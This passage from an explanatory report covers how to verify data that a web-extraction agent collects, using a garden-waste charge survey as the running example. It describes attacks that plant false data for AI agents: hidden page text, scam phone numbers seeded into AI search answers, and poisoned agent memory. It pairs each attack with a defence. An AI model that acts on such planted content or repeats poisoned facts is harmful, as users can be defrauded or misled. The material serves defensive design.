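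*BaRA* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) applies this kind of check to whole collections of text, images and videos. After the agent collects an image or video, software reopens the page in a separate browser session, confirms that the file's address appears there, downloads the file, checks its type and removes duplicates. A text passage must appear word for word in the page's text or share enough words with part of it.

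The table shows the effect of these checks on 50 artificial websites. Accuracy here is the number of correct items divided by the number of distinct items returned or expected. For text, each word counts as an item.

| Item | Accuracy without the checks | Accuracy with the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 94.7% | 95.2% |
| Images | 83.7% | 95.6% |
| Videos | 64.6% | 98.0% |

Real websites were harder. On pages that all four agents in the comparison reached, BaRA's accuracy was 71% for text, 47% for images and 75% for videos. The next best agent scored 48%, 33% and 9%, but the checks may not explain the whole gap because the agents also differed in other ways.

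The gain for text was probably small because accuracy was already high and the rule on shared words is very lenient. The rule divides the number of words two passages share by the number of distinct words across both, and accepts a score as low as 0.1. "The annual charge is £52" and "The annual charge is £40" share four of six distinct words, a score of 0.67, so a wrong price would pass easily. The garden-waste program can ignore differences in spacing or capital letters, but it should require the amount to match exactly.

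### A second reading from a screenshot

A quote check can't detect a missing item, because an omitted item has no quote to check. If a page lists Tuesday and Thursday, but the model returns only "Tuesday" and quotes the line about Tuesday, the answer passes the check. A second, independent reading of the page might find Thursday.

Wu and colleagues provide the closest evidence, although their second model read the same text rather than a screenshot. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen-plus each extracted 76 fields, and by default the software accepted a field only if the two agreed. It could use the measurement files and the quotes to settle disagreements. Together with other checks, this stopped all 17 errors, some real and some deliberately inserted, in the fields that the calculation used. Without the checks, 16 of them would have entered the calculation. All 20 sets of extracted settings then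 produced exactly the right result. This is encouraging, but it comes from one set of test records, and the survey has no measurement files to compare its charges with.

Checking a value against a screenshot can catch errors that a second reading of the same text would miss, because the screenshot bypasses the converter. If the converter has separated £40 from its column heading, two models that receive the converted text may make the same mistake. A screenshot still shows the column, and it doesn't show white text on a white background.

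Suppose each reading gets 5% of the 2,000 annual charges wrong, independently of the other. Exactly one reading will be wrong for

2 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 2,000 = 190

towns, and both will be wrong for 0.05² × 2,000 = 5. If someone resolves every disagreement correctly, at most five wrong charges remain instead of 100. At the 34 seconds per value that the expert at Bayer needed, checking 190 charges takes less than two hours.

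Real errors are unlikely to be this independent. If half of them come from ambiguous wording that causes the same mistake in both readings, 50 wrong charges will pass. The second reading also adds at least one image call per page, and it misses prices in closed panels unless the program opens the panels first. Running it only on pages where the layout matters or the quote check fails would save money but leave some omissions on other pages undetected.

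### Human approval

A person can resolve the disagreements that remain. In Nikolić and colleagues' system, the user sees the agent's question, the text the reading model examined and the proposed answer, and can approve, reject or edit the answer. For the survey, a reviewer should also see the relevant part of the screenshot, because the converted text may have caused the error.

Approving all 10,000 values at 34 seconds each would take about 94 hours and defeat the purpose of the agent. If the automatic checks flag 10% of the values, reviewing only those would take about nine and a half hours. The unreviewed values still need a random audit, because agreement between the checks doesn't prove that a value is right.

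Requiring a reviewer's approval doesn't catch every wrong value. After approving a hundred correct values in a row, a reviewer may stop looking closely. Even a careful reviewer will approve a wrong value of £52 if the page they check it against is outdated and also shows £52.

### Labels that follow a value

Information-flow control labels each value with its source and uses the label to limit what the program can do with the value, whereas the checks so far examine the value itself. When a program combines several values, the result is untrusted if any of them is.

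*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied this to step-by-step web agents. The owners of trusted sites label page elements as trusted or untrusted and specify who may read them. The software replaces an untrusted review with a variable such as `[var_2]`. The main model can pass the variable to a reading model, whose answer goes into another hidden variable. The main model can also reveal the text to itself, but the software then treats everything it produces as untrusted. After that, the user must approve any click or form submission on a trusted site, because the site might act on it in the user's name.

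Untrusted Content Masking lacks this last rule, so the main model receives typed answers directly and can act on them without approval. Zverev and colleagues compared the two methods on 28 artificial websites, using five models, 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. In six of the attacks, the attacker planted false data instead of an instruction. These six succeeded against Untrusted Content Masking in 43.3% to 63.3% of runs, depending on the model. Six scenarios are a small sample, but the result shows that typed answers alone give little protection against false data.

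No attack succeeded against SPIDES, and it completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the ordinary tasks. It cost $0.37 to $1.42 per run, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 for an undefended agent. Users had to approve an average of 1.84 actions per completed task, and in the experiment they were assumed to recognise every unsafe request. The method also needs accurate labels from site owners.

SPIDES restricts actions but allows the reading model's output to go to the user. In an extraction task, that output is the extracted data, so a false charge could go straight into the consumer group's table without breaking any of SPIDES's rules.

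Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, give a mathematical proof of what such labels can guarantee. They designed a small programming language for agents, the LLMbda calculus, in which every value has a label. The proof assistant Lean checked their theorems. The central guarantee is called noninterference. Let *t* be a program's trusted input, let *u* and *u′* be any two untrusted inputs, and let *P*ₜ be the part of the output labelled trusted. In simplified form,

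*P*ₜ(*t*, *u*) = *P*ₜ(*t*, *u′*).

In other words, untrusted data cannot change a value labelled trusted. Because language models are random, the full theorem compares the probabilities of outputs. It also allows untrusted data to affect whether the program finishes.

In the garden-waste program, *t* contains the list of towns, their addresses and the field definitions, while *u* contains the 2,000 pages. The trusted output includes the towns' names and addresses. Every charge, date and phone number comes from *u*, so all 10,000 values are labelled untrusted, and the guarantee still holds but doesn't cover any of the values the group wants.

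The group could relabel the charges as trusted. The LLMbda calculus has an `endorse` operation for this because some useful tasks are impossible without it. In Garby and colleagues' example, an agent sorts an email into one of *n* categories and puts the category in the subject line of its reply. The email's author can influence the subject line by at most log₂ *n* bits, which is very little when *n* is small. A charge in whole pence from £0 to £200 has 20,001 possible values, or about 14.3 bits, enough to choose any price in the range. Endorsing a charge changes its label but doesn't make it more likely to be correct.

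Garby and colleagues ran into this limit when they tested an agent written in the language on simulated banking tasks. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. They consider this outside the scope of information-flow control, because the agent did what the user asked with false information. Forbidding `endorse` blocks the attack, but with one model it also reduced completed tasks from 36 to 30 out of 48.

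More detailed labels than a single "untrusted" one would help the survey somewhat. The calculus allows a builder to label each value with the set of pages that influenced it. A charge labelled only with one town's page could not then depend on another town's page. If the group later discovered that a page was false, ordinary code could find every value it had influenced.

### One record through all the checks

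Suppose a town's page lists £52 a year for a first bin, £40 for a second and £37 for a replacement. It gives Tuesday and Thursday as collection days, 1 April 2026 as the start date and 01632 960123 as the contact number. It also contains a line of white text on a white background, "Annual charge for 2026/27: £0", which the converter failed to remove.

The reading model receives only this page, so the hidden line can't affect any other town's record. All five of the model's answers have the right type.

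| Field | First answer | Result of the checks | Stored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual charge | £0 | Below the range; quote not in the visible text; screenshot gives £52 | £52 |
| Second bin | £37 | Quote found; screenshot gives £40 | £40 |
| Collection days | Tuesday, Thursday | Quote found; screenshot agrees | Tuesday, Thursday |
| Start date | 1 April 2026 | Quote found; screenshot agrees | 1 April 2026 |
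| Contact number | 01632 960199 | Quote not found; a new reading gives 01632 960123, and the screenshot agrees | 01632 960123 |

The program sends the two charges to a reviewer, who looks at the screenshot and approves £52 and £40. The program corrects the contact number automatically, because the new answer passes the quote check and matches the screenshot. Processing the record takes two text calls, one screenshot call and about a minute of the reviewer's time.

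The program stores each value with its quote, both readings, any human decision and a label that names the town's page. The start date passed every check but is wrong, because the town had postponed the service to 13 April and never updated the page.

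## Using extracted facts in datasets, answers and decisions

The harm from a wrong value depends on how people use it. A false start date might make one household put its bin out on the wrong day, but a few dozen false charges could change the survey's conclusion.

### How errors change averages and comparisons

Suppose every town charges £50 for collection and the agent wrongly records collection as free for 5% of the pages. The average recorded charge falls to 0.95 × £50 = £47.50. If the errors are spread evenly across regions, each region's average falls by £2.50, and the regions still look alike.

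Now suppose all 100 misread pages belong to one region with a fifth of the towns, perhaps because one supplier built those websites. A quarter of that region's 400 charges are then recorded as £0, so its average falls to £37.50, while the other regions' averages stay at £50. The error rate is still 5% and the national average is still £47.50, but the table shows a £12.50 regional difference that doesn't exist.

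Errors distort rare categories even more. If 1% of towns really collect for free, and the agent misreads 5% of the others as free, the survey's estimate will be 5.95%, about six times the true share. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same problem in estimates of how many online posts break a platform's rules.

Missing values can do similar damage after extraction. In *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026), language models prepared data from a long-running survey for analysis. The weakest model coded some missing answers as "1" instead of "-1". Its scripts ran without warnings, but in an analysis of income at age 32, the error changed one estimated effect from −£38.64 to £10.60. The consumer group should keep "not stated" in a separate column from the charge so that spreadsheets don't count it as £0.

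### False patterns in model-labelled data

Most research on this problem is about models that label text, for example as toxic or harmless. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated a study of a new drug with 10,000 patients, in which a labeller reads medical notes and records whether each patient had a bad reaction. The drug's true effect was 1.0 on the scale they used.

| Simulated labeller | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
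|---|---|---|
| Makes random mistakes | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses more reactions among patients on the new drug | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses more reactions among the other patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate labeller came closest to the truth because its mistakes did not depend on which drug the patient took.

Yang and Wang also had eight models score essays from a real trial of a reading programme. The original human scores gave an effect of 0.44, while the models' scores gave effects from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not give the effect closest to 0.44.

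*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) shows how such a pattern can arise with a more recent model. The study compared labels from Claude Haiku 5.5 with those of human raters on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that people considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those that used it four or more times. Deeper replies address other people more often, so toxicity by Haiku's labels rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, although by the human labels it fell by 0.12. Rewriting "you" in the third person removed about two thirds of the false rise.

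In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) estimated how often labelling errors lead to a wrong conclusion. They used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science, then tested 2,361 hypotheses on the resulting labels. The conclusion about statistical significance was wrong for about 31% of hypotheses with the best models and half with the smallest. The errors hid real effects more often than they created false ones.

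Those models are now old, and judging a text's ideology is harder than reading a price, so the survey's rate of false conclusions should be lower. But the survey could still produce a false regional difference even if its overall accuracy were good.

### Correcting an average with an audit

A random audit can remove the bias from an average even if nobody corrects the unaudited records. Let *f* be the value the agent extracted for a town and *y* the right one. If the survey has *N* towns and the group audits *n* of them at random, then

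corrected average = (1/*N*) Σ *f* + (1/*n*) Σ (*y* − *f*),

where the first sum covers all the towns and the second only the audited ones. In other words, the group adds the average audited error to the extracted average.

In the example, an audit of 80 towns would find about four false zeros. Each is £50 too low, so the average error is 4 × £50/80 = £2.50, and the corrected average is £50. If the sample contained two false zeros or seven instead, the corrected average would be £48.75 or £51.88. The standard error is about £1.20, so the 95% interval is roughly £2.40 either side of the corrected average.

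Prediction-powered inference makes a first estimate from the model's values for every page, then corrects it using human checks on a random sample. The corrected estimate is unbiased no matter how poor the model is, but a poor model makes it less precise.

The group could also ignore the agent's output and average the 80 audited charges. Suppose true charges vary between towns with a standard deviation of £12. The audit average would then have a standard error of about £1.30, compared with £1.20 for the corrected figure, so the 2,000 extracted charges add very little precision. If the agent misread only 1% of pages as free, the corrected figure would have a standard error of about £0.60.

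A refinement called PPI++ multiplies *f* by a weight *λ* in both sums. Setting *λ* to 0 ignores the agent, and setting it to 1 gives the formula above. With 5% false zeros, the best weight is about 0.53, which reduces the standard error to about £0.90.

A single national correction doesn't remove a false difference between regions. Adding £2.50 everywhere turns £37.50 and £50 into £40 and £52.50, which are still £12.50 apart. The affected region needs its own correction, but a national audit of 80 towns includes only about 16 there, so the correction's standard error would be over £5. Auditing 80 towns in that region would lower it to about £2.20.

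Yue found that a standard correction can make a false pattern stronger. Adjusting for Haiku's overall error rates increased the apparent rise in toxicity from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level. The method assumes that error rates are the same throughout the data, but they varied.

Small random samples can also miss the items that most affect a result. In the worst case in Yue's simulated audits, PPI++ intervals contained the right value only 55% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. Yue's alternative samples more of the influential comments and adjusts the calculation to account for this. With 1,000 human labels, it ruled out Haiku's false rise.

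Baumann and colleagues found that two methods of correcting for errors in model labels reduced false discoveries to the intended rate but increased the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels alone gave a false-discovery rate of about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% for mixing human and model labels without correction.

Checking the extracted charges against the pages corrects the average for misreadings, but not for charges that are out of date on the pages themselves. Correcting the average also doesn't change individual entries in the table, so a resident who looks up a misread town will still find £0.

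### Wrong answers from runs that look normal

Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026), in *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether retries and unexpected steps in an agent's log are a good warning of wrong values. They used 32 tasks with attached files from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. In their system, a coordinator chooses which specialised agent works next, and the agents share results through a common workspace.

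One study compared 614 pairs of runs across three language models, with one run in each pair using clean data and the other corrupted data. Most of the corruption imitated extraction errors: swapped table columns, units changed without changing the labels, altered numbers, missing sections of documents, blurred images and noise added to recordings.

| Steps, compared with the clean run | Final answer | Share of runs |
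|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same | Different | 15.3% |
| Nearly the same | Same | 4.5% |
| Different | Different | 39.9% |
| Different | Same | 40.3% |

The answer had changed in about three out of four cases where the steps looked normal (15.3 out of 19.8), but in only about half of the cases where the steps had changed. These figures come from runs with corrupted data, so they do not measure how often a normal-looking run is wrong in everyday use. An answer counted as changed if it differed from the clean run's answer, which may itself have been wrong.

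Of the runs whose steps changed because of the corruption, 80.6% switched to other agents or tools, 37.4% took extra steps and 25.3% stopped early. Misaligned columns tended to cause problems immediately, while a slightly altered number could pass through extraction and do so only when an agent used it in a calculation.

In one task, symbols in a spreadsheet's number cells increased the run from three steps to nine, but the answer stayed the same. In another, a watermark on an image left the step count unchanged, but the agent omitted some items from a list of fractions. Token use was no better than step count at revealing changed answers, since runs with a normal step count and a changed answer typically used about as many tokens as clean runs.

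A fixed plan's log is even less informative, because the program takes the same steps whether it stores £52 or £0. Monitoring therefore has to examine the values themselves. Mazhar and colleagues suggest simple checks whenever one part of a system passes data to another, such as confirming that table headers line up and numbers are plausible.

### A database of solar cells

Errors in a scientific database can affect many later studies. Perovskites are crystals that convert light into electricity in a newer type of solar cell. Researchers manually compiled a database of 42,400 of these cells, but it covers papers only up to 2021. Shabih, Näsström and colleagues (2026), in *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics*, used a language model to add 7,816 cells from 2,582 newer publications. Their system, PERLA, still monitors journals for new papers.

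PERLA searches the paper for every number the model returns and removes any it can't find. The search allows for different ways of writing a number, so a voltage of 0.548 V also matches "548" in millivolts.

PERLA's second check compares a cell's reported efficiency with the efficiency calculated from its other values, and discards the entry if the two differ by more than 0.2 percentage points. Under standard light, a cell's efficiency in percent is its current density (in mA/cm²) times its voltage times its fill factor (a percentage that describes the cell's electrical quality), divided by 100. A cell with values of 24, 1.1 and 80 must therefore have an efficiency of 21.1%.

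This check catches the mistake when a paper describes several cells and the model combines one cell's voltage with another's current. The number search can't catch it because both numbers are in the paper. The garden-waste fields have no such formula to connect them.

Shabih and colleagues tested the extraction on 101 cells from 20 papers. Claude Sonnet 4, the model they chose, had a precision above 0.9 in every broad category of field. Precision varied more between individual fields and was 95.8% for current density, 93.0% for fill factor and 79.3% for the duration of a processing step. These scores were measured before the checks removed any errors.

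The test may be somewhat generous. Its precision measure covers only fields that appear in both the reference answers and the extraction, so it leaves out values invented for fields that a paper doesn't report. Experts also produced some of the reference answers by correcting output from an early version of the system, and they could easily have accepted plausible values that were already filled in. But the experts fully agreed in only 13% of cases, so any set of reference answers would have been open to dispute.

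In the finished database, 99.6% of PERLA's entries satisfy the efficiency formula, compared with 82.2% of the manual entries. This is weak evidence that PERLA is more accurate, because PERLA discards entries that fail the formula. Some manual entries may fail only because they contain averages for several cells.

The database also shows that the share of analysed iodide-based cells made with methylammonium lead iodide, a common material, fell from 96.3% in the older data to 39.8% in papers from 2022 onwards. People extracted the older data and a model extracted the newer data, so a difference in their errors could look like a change in the science. This drop is probably too large for that to explain it. The evidence for smaller trends, such as the reported fall of 25 millivolts a year in voltage loss, would be stronger if somebody audited samples from both periods in the same way.

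Checks can also remove correct values. PERLA accepts only efficiencies below 27.5% to exclude other types of solar cell. A perovskite cell that exceeded this limit would be missing from the database, so someone looking for the latest record efficiency might not find it.

### Planted phone numbers in search answers

When an AI search tool repeats a false phone number, someone can lose money within minutes. Gizmochina (2025) reports that Alex Rivlin was looking for a number to book a shuttle for a Royal Caribbean cruise and got one from Google's AI Overview. The person who answered asked for a credit card, and Rivlin became suspicious when the requests for fees and personal details continued.

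Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray* describes a similar call to a supposed support line for Swiggy Instamart, an Indian delivery service. The company offered support only by chat, so the correct answer was that it had no phone number.

Couch-Friedman (October 2026) explained in *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* how scammers get many of the fake customer-service numbers into Google's AI answers. They break into the websites of universities, charities, museums and government bodies, then publish PDFs that contain the numbers. Google's AI Overview and AI Mode have presented such numbers as the official lines of major travel companies.

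Marcia Hannon searched Google for a way to reach Swiss International Air Lines and called the number it displayed. She signed an authorisation for what she thought were new tickets. An online marketplace with no connection to the airline billed her card $4,500, but American Express flagged the charge as suspicious and did not approve it. Couch-Friedman doesn't say whether the phone number came from an AI answer or an ordinary search result.

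Israeli researchers found active campaigns against 374 well-known brands, according to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026). Thousands of new posts appear each day, and AI tools can keep using stored copies after a site removes the original. When the researchers reported their findings, Google replied that its reward programme for security flaws did not cover misleading AI answers. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible" because a model's answers vary.

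Madhyamam reports that Google had earlier said it had added safeguards and had advised users to compare the results of several searches. Comparing results offers little protection if scammers have put the same number on many sites.

These reports don't measure how often AI answers contain a fake number. The closest figures concern online shops. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a study by the company Podqi in which risky shopping sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed such a site, 57% recommended it and only 9% warned against it.

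The contact number is therefore probably the most dangerous of the five garden-waste fields. A planted PDF on a town's own website would satisfy a rule that prefers official sources and pass the quote and screenshot checks. The program should take the number only from the page on the group's trusted list, then compare it with an independent directory or last year's record. If the number has changed, someone should confirm it through a contact the group already trusts before publishing it.

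### False facts in an agent's memory

Some agents save facts for later tasks, so a false value can reappear long after anyone has looked at its source. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a constructed example from the security company Forcepoint, in which an assistant reads a page about travel disruption. Hidden text on the page presents "ABC Travel Support" as the official emergency booking provider, and the assistant saves this as a fact. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends ABC Travel Support.

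The scenario involved no real customer and doesn't show how often such an attack would work. MINJA, a separate academic attack, got false records into agents' memories more than 95% of the time and achieved its final aim more than 70% of the time. But it used ordinary messages to the agent rather than web pages, and a later paper noted that the test conditions were idealised.

Forcepoint suggests storing each memory with its source, the type of source, whether the user confirmed it and a risk score. A new contact or supplier, or a phrase such as "from now on", would raise the score. If a new memory contradicts an old one, the agent would hold the new one until the user decides. TechRadar points out that a false memory that passes these checks will still influence the agent.

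Memory can also undermine a fixed plan. If the garden-waste agent saves notes about each town, and the model reads them before writing next year's program, text from this year's pages could influence the plan even though the model has not opened any of next year's pages. Facts saved from pages should therefore count as page content, which the program can read while it runs but the model that writes the program should not.

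### Deciding which values to release

A check is worth its cost if it prevents enough harm. Let *p* be the probability that a value is wrong, *d* the share of such errors the check catches, *L* the total harm a wrong value would do before someone corrects it, and *c* the cost of the check. The check pays for itself when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that it costs 20p for a person to review a value and that the review catches every error. If 1% of charges are wrong and each wrong one wastes £2 of readers' time, reviewing a charge prevents only 2p of harm on average, so it isn't worthwhile. Reviewing a contact number is worthwhile even if only 0.1% are fraudulent, provided each fraudulent number would cost callers £3,000, because the review then prevents £3 of harm on average.

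*L* is smaller when an error is easy to reverse. The group can correct its own web table in minutes, but it can't recall a payment or a printed leaflet. The same value may therefore need different checks for different uses:

| Use | Harm from an error | Ease of reversal | Check before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| National average | A slightly wrong figure | Easy | Random audit and correction |
| Comparison of regions | A false finding | Hard once newspapers repeat it | Separate audit in each region |
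| One town's charge | A misled resident | Easy in an online table | Automatic checks, with a person reviewing flagged values |
| Contact number | Fraud | Often impossible | Independent source for every number |
| Fact in an agent's memory | Repeated wrong answers | Easy only if someone can find the entry | Stored source, expiry date and user confirmation |
| Automatic payment | Lost money | Hard | Approval by a person who has checked the value independently |

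If a value fails the check for one use, the group can still release it for another. For example, an unreviewed charge can count towards an audited average while the public table shows "awaiting confirmation" for that town.

### Tracing and withdrawing bad values

Each value should keep its stored source details when it leaves the agent. A spreadsheet of towns and charges is easier to read without them, but then nobody can trace an error to its source. The group can keep the public table short by giving each row an identifier that links to the stored details. In PERLA, each entry links to its paper through a DOI, a permanent identifier for publications.

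Figures calculated from the values need a similar record. In Mazhar and colleagues' experiment, the software logged which earlier results each output depended on, so they could identify everything that relied, directly or indirectly, on a corrupted item. For the survey, this means recording which version of the data produced each average, ranking and chart.

Suppose the group learns in June that a web supplier's shared footer contained a false charge from March to May, and that 300 towns use this supplier. It should then:

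1. Find every value that came from those towns' pages during those months.
2. Mark the values as withdrawn, and keep the originals so that others can see what changed.
3. Fetch the pages again, or phone the towns if the pages are still unreliable.
4. Recalculate every figure that used the withdrawn values.
5. Publish a new version of the data with a list of the changes, and notify anyone known to have used the old one.
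6. Remove the values from caches and agents' memories.

Until the new charges are ready, the group could publish an average for the other 1,700 towns, but it should say that the average covers only those towns. If the 300 missing towns are mostly rural and rural towns charge less, the temporary average will be higher than the average for all 2,000 towns, even though every charge in it is correct.
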